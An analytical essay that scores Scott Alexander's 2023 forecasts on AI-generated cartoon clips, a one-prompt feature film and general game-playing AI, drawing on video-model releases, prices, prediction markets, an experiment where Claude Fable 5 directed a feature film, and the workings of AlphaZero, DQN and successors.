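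Early systems made silent clips. A separate model could add sound afterwards, but it had to fit the speech to lip movements that were already fixed. Newer systems generate sound and picture together. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, describes this approach. The system passes information between the sound and the picture while both are still partly noise, so it can adjust each to fit the other.

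Keeping a character the same from clip to clip is also difficult. The prompt "a worried orange fox in a raincoat" fits thousands of foxes, so two clips made from it will probably show different ones. Reference images solve much of this problem. The encoder compresses a drawing of the fox, which the network can then use at every step. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash accepts up to six reference images, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 accepts 30, along with ten video clips and ten sound clips, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

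### Why clips last only seconds

Most of these networks are transformers, the type of network used in language models. A transformer divides the compressed video into patches and, in the simplest design, compares every patch with every other. If each patch covers a two-by-two block of positions, the encoder described above produces 21,600 patches per second. A 15-second clip then has 324,000 patches, so each layer of the network compares about 105 billion pairs at every step. Doubling the clip's length quadruples the number of pairs. Engineers can greatly reduce the computation by skipping some comparisons, but the end of the clip may then no longer match the beginning.

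A user can make a longer video by having the model continue an existing clip. With Omni 1.2 Flash, each extension adds three to ten seconds, up to a total of 30 seconds. ByteDance advertises that repeated extensions with Seedance 2.5 can produce videos several minutes long.

The weakness of this method is drift, a gradual change in the characters, colours or setting. Suppose each extension has a 95% chance of keeping the fox recognisable. A two-minute cartoon made in ten-second pieces needs eleven extensions, and the fox would stay recognisable through all of them about 57% of the time, so someone has to watch each piece and redo the bad ones.

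Some systems generate only one frame, or a few frames, at a time. The network uses a limited number of earlier frames, so the computation needed per second of video stays constant and the video can in principle run for ever. But the network bases each new frame on earlier ones, including any mistakes in them. A network trained only on real footage has not learned to correct its own mistakes, and after a while the colours may burn out or the fox may turn into a dog. Engineers reduce the problem by training the network to continue its own imperfect output, or by adding noise to the earlier frames during training so that it relies on them less. Even then, a character who leaves the picture may look different on returning if the network is no longer using the frames that showed them.

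### Length, sound and price since 2023

In June 2023 the New York company Runway opened Gen-2, a model that made silent four-second clips, to the public. In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, which made silent clips of up to a minute. Google's Veo 3 added speech and sound effects in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2 did the same that September.

Since then the main changes in the leading models have been longer clips and lower prices. ByteDance's model made clips of 4 to 15 seconds, according to its technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026), and the next version doubled the maximum to 30. Google raised its limit from ten seconds to 15 in November (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Two other Chinese models also reached 30 seconds, Kling 4.0 in October (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync*) and Sand.ai's MAGI-2 in November (Faisal,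 2026, *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*).

All the models below generate sound. The lengths and resolutions are those at release.

| Model | Released | Longest single clip | Highest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | September 2025 | 12 seconds for developers | 720p |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | October 2025 | 8 seconds | 1080p |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | February 2026 | 15 seconds | 720p |
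| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | July 2026 | 30 seconds | 1080p |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | November 2026 | 15 seconds | 4K, by enlarging |
| MAGI-2 (Sand.ai) | November 2026 | 30 seconds | 1080p |

In October, ByteDance raised Seedance 2.5's resolution to 4K, nine times as many pixels as 720p, and offered that version to about 20 studios and directors, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026).

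Prices have fallen quickly. Google's documentation listed Veo 3.1 at $0.40 per second, according to a developer's post on the company's forum, *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*. Google Cloud priced the first version of Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 per second, and TrustList puts version 1.2 at about $0.07 per second for 720p. Alexander imagined a whole film costing two dollars. That would have bought five seconds of video from Veo 3.1 and now buys nearly half a minute from Omni.

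### OpenAI's closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora's app and developer service. A spokesperson gave the reasons in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026): the company was narrowing its focus, its demand for computing was growing, and Sora's researchers would continue simulating the physical world to help with robotics. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the developer service.

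The app's downloads had also fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and invest a billion dollars in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed before any money changed hands. Field (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that Sora seemed to use a huge amount of computing without earning enough to justify it, and industry sources thought it had fallen behind its rivals. Campaigners and academics had complained about deepfakes and non-consensual images, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), but OpenAI gave computing and priorities as its reasons for the shutdown.

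None of this refutes the cartoon forecast, because other companies' models could do the same job. But it does raise doubts about longer videos, which need more computing and may be just as hard to sell at a profit.

### When the forecast came true

The forecast is best counted as fulfilled in February 2024, a year after Alexander made it. OpenAI's Sora samples from that month included an animated clip of a fluffy monster gazing at a candle, which closely matched its written prompt. The clip was silent, and OpenAI had chosen which samples to show. If ordinary people must have access, the date could be that summer, when Runway and Kling's owner, Kuaishou, opened comparable models to users. If a YouTube cartoon has to include speech, the date could be the arrival of Veo 3, which was still more than two and a half years before the deadline.

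In early 2026, ByteDance measured something close to "kind of resembles" when it rated how well clips followed written prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. It counted 3 or more as usable and 4 or more as satisfying.

| Model | Usable | Satisfying |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 85% | 51% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 63% | 23% |
| Kling 3.0 | 59% | 21% |
| Veo 3.1 | 54% | 12% |

ByteDance designed this test and its own model won, so the size of the lead may be exaggerated. On Arena, a website where people choose between clips from two unnamed models, Seedance 2.0 also ranked first in April 2026, but its 79-point lead over Veo 3.1 means people would prefer it about 61% of the time, by the usual formula for such ratings. Still, ByteDance had no reason to overstate its competitors' results, and by its count even Veo 3.1 followed the prompt acceptably more than half the time.

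A user also doesn't have to accept the first result. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* describes making three or four cheap drafts at 360p and comparing them. At version 1.2's prices, four ten-second drafts cost about 92 cents.

The remaining errors are mostly in the details. A clip may broadly follow a prompt but have a character enter from the left instead of the right, or skip the second of three actions. ByteDance admits in *Seedance 2.0* that lips and speech can fail to match when several characters talk, which can make a line seem to come from the wrong one. It also lists slight deformations, implausible movement in unusual situations, and trouble keeping several characters consistent. The Chinese business site 钛媒体 tested the next version in *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* and found its clips longer and steadier, though the details still fell short. These faults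 would matter to a director, but they hardly matter for a clip that only has to "kind of" resemble the request. Odd movement is also less of a problem in a cartoon, since no one knows exactly how an invented character such as a talking teapot should walk.

### What the early result implies about Alexander

Alexander's Brier score for this forecast is 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. His score would be the same if the clip had arrived on the last day of 2027.

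The date is further evidence, but it doesn't affect the score. If Alexander thought AI had the same chance of making such a clip every month until it succeeded, his 40% over almost five years implies about 10% for the first year. On the same assumption, a 90% forecast implies about 38%. A yes by the deadline favours the 90% forecast over his by 2.25 to 1, while a yes within a year favours it by nearly four to one. But Alexander never gave a yearly breakdown, and if he expected most of the progress to come later, his figure for the first year would have been below 10%.

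So he was probably too cautious about video, though not necessarily about AI in general. In 2018 he had raised the possibility that AI would generate images and stories from a prompt by 2023, which he later recalled he did not think was "on the radar" at the time. The loose wording makes it hard to tell what kind of mistake he made. If Phenaki's blurry videos were good enough, he misjudged what researchers had already done rather than what they would do later.

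The early yes on the cartoon clip is some reason, though not a strong one, to raise his 2% forecast for a studio-quality film. The film would probably rely on the same technology, but a thirty-second clip hardly needs a plot.

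## A studio-quality feature film from one prompt

Alexander gave AI a 2% chance of making a studio-quality feature film from one prompt, the lowest of his five probabilities. Such a film needs much the same video models as a cartoon clip, but it also needs hundreds of shots that fit together, a two-hour story, and the quality of productions that cost studios a hundred million dollars or more. Other forecasters have since answered easier versions of the question.

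| Version | Quality required | Length | Price and access | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's post (2023) | Equal to existing big-budget films | Two hours, in his example | Two dollars, in his example | 2% |
| Manifold, main market | "More or less comparable" to a studio film, or "pretty good" | 120 minutes, in the example | No price limit, and a private system counts | 38% in May 2025, 26% in April 2026 |
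| Manifold, companion market | The level of *The Room* | A full film | No price limit | 68% in September 2024 |
| FutureSearch (mid-2026) | Broadly comparable to a big-budget film | At least 90 minutes | No price limit, and a private system counts | "Very unlikely" |

The two-hour length and two-dollar price come from a scene Alexander imagined, and his 2% applies only to the film's quality. If the price were also a condition, even 2% would be generous. At Google's November 2026 price of about $0.07 per second, two hours of footage cost $504 if every shot comes out right the first time. If the price fell again by the same proportion as it had since Veo 3.1, the film would cost about $88. Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able*, inspired by Alexander's question, requires a system that is open to the public and can make a film for less than about $100.

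### Why the market price fell

In late May 2025, just after Google released Veo 3, the main market stood at 38%. Traders on Manifold admiringly posted examples of the model's output, but one remarked that the price had hardly moved. By mid-April 2026 it had fallen to 26%. OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier that it was closing Sora, and some traders had bet "no" in response. One of them later wondered whether that had been hasty.

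The passing of time could explain the whole fall. Suppose that a suitable film is equally likely to appear in any month until one does. In May 2025 there were about 31 months left before the deadline, and in April 2026 about 20 and a half. A price of 38% at the first date then implies this price at the second:

1 − (1 − 0.38)^(20.5 / 31.25) ≈ 0.27

The actual price was 26%. On the same assumption, it should be about 18% in early December 2026. But few people can have thought a studio-quality film was as likely in June 2025 as in December 2027. Traders who expected one near the deadline, if at all, had no reason to lower their estimates because a year had passed without one, so any fall in their estimates must reflect disappointment with the technology or the companies.

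Neither price deserves much weight. A bet on this market ties up play money until 2028, and Manifold no longer lends traders money against such positions. A "no" trader on the companion market complained in Manifold's comments that savvy traders now mostly avoid five-year questions. In April 2025, a single bet of 2,500 units of play money moved the main price from 39% to 37%, according to Manifold's trading record.

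### How much of the gap is wording

The companion market gives a rough idea of how much the required quality matters. In September 2024 it traded at 68%, which a trader called almost twice the main market's price, so the main price was probably near 35%. The odds, meaning the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, were therefore about 2.1 in the companion market and 0.54 in the main one. Lowering the standard from a studio film to *The Room* multiplied the odds by about four.

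The step from "pretty good" to "equal to existing big-budget films" may be about as large. If so, it would lower the market's 26% to roughly 8%. Getting from 8% to Alexander's 2% takes another factor of about four, so the wording explains perhaps half of the gap in odds. The rest is real disagreement between Alexander in 2023 and traders who have seen three more years of video models. This is only an estimate, since nobody has given odds on both wordings on the same day.

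FutureSearch, the company whose AI forecaster Alexander had tried in 2024, assessed a question worded nearly the same as the market's and was closer to his view, though it gave no percentage. It noted that leading models still made clips lasting only seconds, and that people had chosen and edited the shots in the feature films already made with AI. It saw some chance that a large laboratory would build a system in which a language model writes the script and runs the video, voice and music models, and would show the result without releasing the system.

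### A feature film directed by Claude

Traders had been discussing such a system for years. In May 2025, one described a simple program on Manifold. A language model would turn the prompt into a synopsis, then scenes, then shots. An image model would draw the first frame of each shot, a video model would animate it, and the program would join the shots together. Another trader replied that he had a script ready and needed $3,000 of computing to run it, but doubted the result would be worth the money.

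In July 2026 a hobbyist with a small YouTube channel, mostly of AI music videos, put a more elaborate version into practice to find out whether a language model could make a feature film on its own. The source was *The House on the Borderland*, a 1908 horror novel by William Hope Hodgson about a recluse who fights off pig-like creatures and has visions of the end of the world. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 acted as director and used eleven other models.

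| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Storyboard, code, coordination and review | Claude Fable 5 |
| Laborious work that had to be done well | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Independent reviews | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Checking the picture | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Checking the sound | Whisper |
| First frames and reference images | Nano Banana 2 |
| Corrections to reference images | gpt-image-2 |
| Narration | edge-tts |
| Music | Suno v5.5 |
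| Single clips of high quality | Gemini Omni Flash |
| Chains of linked clips | Veo 3.1 Fast |
| Cheap clips | Veo 3.1 Lite |

Fable wrote a storyboard and the prompts for each shot, supervised hours of video generation, fixed software bugs, and suggested and made changes to the storyboard. The hobbyist watched each cut and wrote notes, typically about 400 lines, for the models to act on.

The finished film runs for 6,454 seconds, or about 108 minutes, and consists of 849 clips. The models generated 6,358 clips totaling 51,461 seconds, so about seven-eighths of the footage went unused. At $0.10 per second, Google's price for Omni Flash at the time, the footage in the film would have cost $645 and all the footage $5,146. The language models ran on subscriptions of $200 a month, but at ordinary prices their work would probably have cost another $5,000. The total of about $10,000 is roughly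 five thousand times Alexander's two dollars, but less than a Hollywood production spends in a day.

The hobbyist judged the result a failure by any standard except that of small YouTube channels, but thought Fable worked well on its own. One cause of the failure was Fable's poor sense of time. Its first storyboard came to 49 minutes, although the instructions asked for a feature film and the novel takes five hours to read aloud. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the storyboard and did not flag the length. Fable also mistimed single shots, fitting several actions and some dialogue into eight seconds, or writing thirty seconds of narration for forty seconds of picture.

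The video models also made mistakes. Hodgson's monsters came out as ordinary pigs. Veo confused left with right, skipped actions, gave lines to the wrong character, and rarely followed instructions to leave something out. The software could retry a failed shot, but retries were more likely to fail than first attempts. This would be expected if some shots are too hard for the model, because the easier shots tend to succeed early and the harder ones are left to retry.

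Reviewing the work was just as difficult. When a clip or a piece of music came back mediocre, Fable had trouble telling whether its instructions or the other model was at fault. It also lost track of the notes. It would deal with the most common kinds of error and assume the job was finished, so the hobbyist saw the remaining mistakes again on a third or fifth viewing.

People who discussed the film online found most scenes physically plausible but often could not tell why anything was happening. In one scene, two characters admire a waterfall while facing away from it. In another, a man drops a bottle and then eats his glass, which has turned into a cookie. The heavy narration suits a story told as a diary, but it also had to explain things the pictures failed to show. The creator of the low-quality market wrote on Manifold that a film must not be "too painful" to watch to the end, and that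 the characters must usually advance the plot. It is doubtful whether this film meets even that standard, although it took its plot from a published novel and had a person giving notes.

The hobbyist expects all these problems to be gone by the end of 2027, the day before Alexander's deadline. The argument is strongest for the problem with timing, because Claude also badly misjudges how long software projects take, which gives Anthropic strong reasons unrelated to film to fix it. The argument is weaker for the video models, because fewer of the leading laboratories now compete to have the best one. A viewer who made that point expected films to stop being obviously silly within two years, by July 2028. That would be about six months too late, and "not obviously silly" is a much lower standard than studio quality.

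### Films with a crew

AI has done better with professionals in charge. *Hell Grind* is a 95-minute fantasy about four street thieves whose failed robbery opens a door to the underworld. It was made by Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells AI video tools. Its chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen Daily that the company made the film to test whether AI could sustain a whole feature.

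In its announcement, carried in Woman.ph's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, Higgsfield credits a team of 15 directors, camera specialists and editors. They used ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and two Higgsfield models. For the first 25 minutes, they generated 16,181 clips and kept 253 shots, or one clip in 64. If the rest of the film needed as many clips per minute, the total would be about 61,000.

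The company says the film cost under $500,000, of which $400,000 went on computing. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* took the figure to reflect what the clips cost, or would cost, on Higgsfield's platform, so the company may not have spent that much. The announcement describes a 14-day "generation window", which would leave out the writing and any other preparation. News On AIR's *New film made entirely using AI premiered at Cannes Film Festival* (2026) gave 14 days as the time it took to create the film, and Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* did the same but added "purportedly". The 15 people would have had to generate an average of about 290 clips each per day to produce 61,000 in that time, and somebody would also have had to review them.

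Higgsfield's Cannes premiere was only a private industry preview in the town. Reviewers were unimpressed. Barlow attended the London premiere and concluded in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in two weeks* (2026) that Hollywood could stop panicking, at least for now. FutureSearch collected faults from reviews of the year's AI features, including nonsensical plots, jittery pictures, weak fight choreography, awkward dialogue and changing accents. It also describes *Dreams of Violets*, another AI film, as a work of heavy human selection and editing. At 75 minutes, that film is also shorter than FutureSearch's 90-minute minimum.

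The most ambitious attempt so far, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, reached an American cinema on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) called it the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. AI generated every image in the film, which links four stories about a declining future Earth. The director, Zack London, had built a following with AI science-fiction shorts under the name Gossip Goblin. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, described the film as a possible test of whether audiences will accept such work.

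About 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year on the film, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). If all of them worked those hours all year, the total was nearly 97,000 hours. Human actors performed all the voices, and people made the music. *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) lists a co-writer, editors, animators and foley artists (who make sound effects such as footsteps) among the crew.

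No professional reviews had appeared by the end of the opening weekend. The audience comments that Camp found ranged from "boring, bad visuals" to "deeply resonant", and nobody had checked whether the commenters had seen the film. One commenter who likes AI videos thought it looked "mostly beautiful" but had a poor story and made for a sleepy evening. A better test will come on 22 January 2027, when the film opens widely. If critics and paying audiences then judge its visuals equal to a studio film's, that would settle the visual part of Alexander's forecast a year early.

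### Who chooses the shots

None of these films would satisfy the forecast, even if critics loved them, because Alexander's question is about an AI that makes a film on request. London told reporters that he had not "clicked a button and out came a movie". People wrote the story, performed the parts and chose the pictures for his film. AI replaced the cameras, the sets and the animators' drawings, so he compares it to a new kind of computer graphics.

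Another Manifold market, *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?*, has more exact rules than Alexander's. The prompt may have up to 2,048 characters. The producers may show several finished films to focus groups and release the best, but a film does not count if a person joins the shots together or picks the best next shot. Alexander has not adopted this rule, but traders have mostly interpreted his market in a similar way. When one asked on Manifold whether a prompt could be as long as a model can read, others replied that a full script would not count.

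Choosing between finished films is much less effective than choosing between shots. If 99% of a system's shots were good enough, only about one in 5,000 films of 849 shots, the number in the July experiment, would have no bad shots. A person who could replace single shots would need to replace only eight or nine per film on average. The makers of *Hell Grind* threw away 63 clips for each one they kept, and a focus group could not have made that selection once the film was finished.

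A one-prompt system therefore has to recognise its own bad shots. If half of the clips are good and a reviewing model accepts every good clip but also lets through a share m of the bad ones, the share of bad shots in the finished film is:

m / (1 + m)

Half is a fair figure, because ByteDance rated 51% of Seedance 2.0's clips as satisfying for prompt-following. A reviewer that misses one bad clip in twenty would leave about 40 bad shots among 849, or one every two and a half minutes. To leave fewer than ten, it could miss no more than about one in 85. The reviewing models in the July experiment fell far short of that standard. This arithmetic treats shots as independent and ignores the worst continuity errors, which a reviewer can see only by comparing two shots.

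### The case for yes

The best reason to expect a yes is that language models are already good at much of the work. In July 2026, Fable could run a production for hours without help, and its main weakness was its judgment about time, pictures and sound. Companies want AI to have that judgment for reasons other than film-making. An AI agent that can watch a screen recording and notice what went wrong would be useful to any office, and the same skill would let it reject a bad shot.

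Once a model can judge shots, money can make up for a poor video generator. At $0.07 per second, a million dollars buys nearly 2,000 takes of every shot in a two-hour film, compared with the 64 that *Hell Grind* used. A large laboratory could easily afford that, and the market question sets no limit on cost. Some shots would fail on every take, but a good director would notice and rewrite the scene.

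The short clips are less of an obstacle than they seem, because big-budget films cut every few seconds anyway. The shots in *Hell Grind*'s first episode average about six seconds and those in the July film less than eight. Keeping a character's look and voice the same from one shot to the next matters more, and the reference images and sound clips that newer models accept help with that. Tianwei Yin, a researcher who helped to develop a frame-by-frame video generator, told Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* that he expected systems to generate five-minute clips within about a year and, by combining existing technologies, hour-long clips not long after.

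A trader on Manifold argued that extending a video gets easier as it gets longer, since a model has to learn how objects move to go from one second to two, but hardly anything more to go from one hour to two. This is right about physics, but the second hour of a film has to build on the first. If the heroine hides a gun in the tenth minute, for example, it must still be there in the ninetieth, and the audience must have had a reason to remember it.

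### The case for no

Sceptics expect AI to fail at that kind of planning. An AI trader called Terminator2 on the main market put the chance at 12 to 15% in spring 2026 and bet on "no". It argued on Manifold that a film needs characters who behave consistently and change for a reason, acting as well as movement, and a director's decisions about pace and tension. It said better clips would not provide any of these.

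The films of 2026 only partly support the argument. Viewers complained about the stories in *Hell Grind* and *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, but people helped write both, so these complaints are little evidence of how well an AI would write. The evidence on acting is more relevant. London had a strong incentive to show what AI could do, but he still hired human actors for all the voices. Inconsistent accents would spoil a serious film no matter how good its visuals were.

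Editing may be the hardest part to automate, because it depends on noticing small differences in timing, which the July system did worst at. In 2025, a trader who had a program for making films said that turning a screenplay into shots worth watching takes a director's eye. Another trader suspected that directors tell themselves this for comfort, since most viewers do not notice such finesse. But badly edited scenes do bore viewers, even if they cannot say what is wrong.

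It is also unclear who would pay for such a system. FutureSearch thinks companies have better commercial reasons to sell tools to film-makers than to replace them. It cites Google's partnership with the studio A24, worth about $75 million, as a sign of serious investment in long AI video, but a film studio presumably wants its directors to keep control. Inquisitr reports that Edward Saatchi, who produced *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, reassures doubtful cinemas that the film is "human-made". The Academy that awards the Oscars ruled in November that the film could not compete as an animated feature, because its rules define animation as a human craft. A film with no human crew would be even harder to sell. Alexander's example, a crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars, would also raise legal trouble, since a laboratory would need permission from the owners of both to show it.

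### Three conditions

For the market to pay out on "yes", three things must happen. Somebody must have a capable system by the deadline, somebody must confirm that it made a film from one prompt, and Alexander must judge the film good enough. The probability is:

P(yes) = P(system) × P(confirmation, given a system) × P(approval, given both)

If the three factors are equal, each is the cube root of the overall probability. The market's 26% therefore requires about 64% at each step, and Alexander's 2% about 27%. Someone who thinks each step is a little more likely than not, say 55%, should forecast around 17%, well below the market.

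One objection is that the steps are correlated, because rapid progress would make all three more likely. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a year of rapid progress, in which each step has a 90% chance, and that otherwise each has only a 6% chance. The chance that all three happen is then 18%, nearly all of it from the year of rapid progress. Each step has a 27% chance overall, so multiplying the three separate chances would give only 2%. Anyone who reached 2% that way could easily be too low by a factor of nine.

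The formula avoids this error because its second and third factors assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. But then 27% for each step makes little sense. A company with a machine that makes good films would very probably show it to somebody, if only to impress investors, so 80% seems fair for confirmation. Approval might be 65% likely under the market's wording, because "pretty good" is a lenient standard and Alexander judged AI pictures generously. With these figures, the market's 26% implies an even chance that a capable system will exist by the deadline, and 2% implies a chance of about one in 26.

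An even chance looks too high thirteen months before the deadline, since the best-documented attempt at an AI-directed feature showed a man eating his glass. One in 26 looks too low, given how much of that production Fable managed unaided and how quickly language and video models are improving. A 30% chance of a capable system would make the market's version about 16% likely. Alexander's stricter version needs a better system, which must then pass a stricter judgment. If those have chances of 10% and 50%, his version is 5% likely, more than twice his figure.

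## Any computer game, with unlimited practice

Alexander gave a 25% chance that an off-the-shelf AI, "given a random computer game" and unlimited practice, could play as well as a mediocre human.

The other terms in the Astral Codex Ten post favour the AI. It gets an API, which lets one program control another, so it may never have to look at a screen or press a key. Programmers also get a few days to adapt it, though they are not allowed to redesign it.

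By 2019 AI had beaten professionals at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, so Alexander almost certainly believed that machines could learn hard games. But a large team had spent months or years on each of those systems. The forecast is difficult to meet because "off-the-shelf" and "random" mean that the system must be able to learn a game its makers never had in mind.

Alexander wrote of an AI playing "against itself", which makes sense for chess or a fighting game. But Tetris and most puzzle and adventure games have no opponent. For these, the forecast must mean unlimited practice, or it would leave out a large share of the "arbitrary" games it is supposed to cover.

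"Mediocre" is vague too. For an online game that ranks its players, the obvious standard is the player in the middle of the ranking, but most games have no such standard. In research on old Atari games, the usual human standard came from professional games testers who had practised each game for two hours, according to AI Impacts' *Atari early*. These testers were probably better than most people would be after two hours, but worse than an enthusiast.

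### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest example of self-play. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without data from human games.

Its core is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs p, a probability for each legal move, and v, an estimate of the result for the player to move. The estimate ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

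Before each move, the software searches ahead. It follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, gets p and v for that position from the network, and uses v to update its opinion of every move on the way there. At each position s along the line, it picks the move a with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far after that move. N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s, a) counts the times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second part is large for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them. In training, AlphaZero follows 800 such lines before each move.

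The share of the search that went to each move, written π, is usually a better guide than p, because the search has looked ahead and the network has not. The software picks its move according to π and plays the game to the end. It then goes back over the positions and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the result, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term penalises bad estimates of who was winning. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's, and the third, with a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search divided its effort among them 10%, 10% and 80%. The second term is then 1.48. It would have been 0.64, the lowest possible, if the network's probabilities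 had matched the search's, so training raises the probability the network gives the third move.

The better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to copy. AlphaZero repeated this cycle over 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It overtook the strongest conventional chess program after about four hours.

Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little, but a copy is always about as good as the player. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) similarly argues that a system trained on a fixed set of examples can only be as good as the set, while the games produced by self-play improve with the player. But in a game where strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, a player may keep changing strategy without improving,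 because it learns to beat its latest copy and forgets how to beat an older one.

To learn a game, AlphaZero needs the exact rules, not just an API, and they must run fast enough for it to try hundreds of continuations before every move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also notes that people must design AlphaZero's input and output layers by hand. For a board game, that work might be possible within Alexander's few days.

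### Games with a score but no opponent

Self-play is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. In a single-player game, the reward is usually the score.

DeepMind's DQN, published in its best-known form in 2015, learned Atari games from the picture and the score. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after pressing button a in situation s. After each press, training moves the estimate towards:

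r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

r is the reward from the press, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the buttons a′ available there. The constant γ is slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count for more. If a shot earns 10 points, the best next press has an estimate of 50 and γ is 0.99, the target is 59.5. Over many rounds, the value of scoring spreads back to the earlier moves that made it possible. DQN mostly presses the button with the highest estimate but sometimes presses one at random, because otherwise it would never find anything better.

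DQN got more than three quarters of the tester's score in 29 of 49 games after about 39 days' worth of play at each. That is roughly the level of a mediocre human, and DeepMind reached it eight years before Alexander's forecast.

In 2019 MuZero combined this kind of learning with AlphaZero's search. It does not need the rules, because it learns to predict the next reward, the likely result and the promising moves. It chooses a move by searching through these predictions. After training on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, MuZero played most of them far better than the testers. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb ladders, jump gaps and avoid a skull to fetch a key before scoring anything.

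In 2020, Agent57, another DeepMind system, became the first to beat the testers on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It received a bonus for reaching situations it had not seen before, and it learned for each game how much to explore and how much to pursue the score. It took nearly 80 billion frames per game, or 42 years of play at 60 frames per second. Two years later, DeepMind researchers cut this to 390 million frames, or 75 days.

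### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Google DeepMind (2026) places AlphaStar, which reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, in a line of increasingly general systems that began with DQN. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate the human players in 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to put it above 84% of ranked human players. Self-play against a varied set of opponents, including old versions of itself, then raised it above 99.8%.

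So AlphaStar passed the mediocre human by copying people. This shortcut is useful for a popular online game with a large archive of matches, but a randomly chosen game seldom has such an archive. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* describes a much smaller project that also trained an agent first to imitate human play, in the online strategy game Generals.io, and then improved it by self-play. The project was a master's thesis and took longer than a few days.

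OpenAI's Dota 2 team, OpenAI Five, did without human games. It played only against copies of itself and got through 45,000 years of play in ten months, according to IMD's *An AI taught itself to play a video game*. If a professional practises for 10,000 hours, that is 1.14 years of continuous play. The ratio is therefore:

45,000 / 1.14 ≈ 40,000 to 1

OpenAI Five beat the world champions only at a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 characters. It received the state of the match as numbers from an API, and its engineers had designed rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold.

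The ratio overstates what Alexander's forecast requires, because OpenAI Five passed mediocre players long before it finished training. It also makes people look more efficient than they are, since professionals have years of experience with other games and learn from the strategies of thousands of rivals. Under Alexander's terms, slow learning makes the test expensive but doesn't count against the AI.

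### How far one system can go without redesign

DeepMind's DreamerV3 has the best claim to be an off-the-shelf learner. It learns a model of the game from its own play and does most of its practice inside that model, as a person might mentally rehearse a difficult jump. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, though DreamerV3 had to train a separate model and player for each. Separate training is acceptable here because Alexander ruled out redesigning the AI, but not retraining it.

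DreamerV3 appeared in January 2023, a month before the forecast. It was the first system to complete the many steps needed to obtain a diamond in the building game Minecraft without human examples. But its makers rewarded it for each of twelve milestones along the way and made blocks easier to break. For a random game, someone would have to devise similar help, and would have to know the game to do it well.

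Such systems are often criticised for not adapting. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, about a paper by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues, explains that moving on-screen objects or changing their colours can be enough to make a trained system fail. This is a serious problem when an AI must play without practice, but it matters much less here because the AI can practise on the changed version too.

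### Writing the game or the player as code

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models that write programs. A single model can adapt to a new game by reading its rules, as a programmer would. This gives "off-the-shelf AI" a meaning that Alexander may not have had in mind.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a working copy of a game from its rules in plain English and records of five playthroughs. The code listed the legal moves, worked out the result of each, and kept score. The software tested this code against the records and returned any errors to the model for correction. Before every move, a search program then looked through 1,000 continuations in the finished copy, broadly as AlphaZero does.

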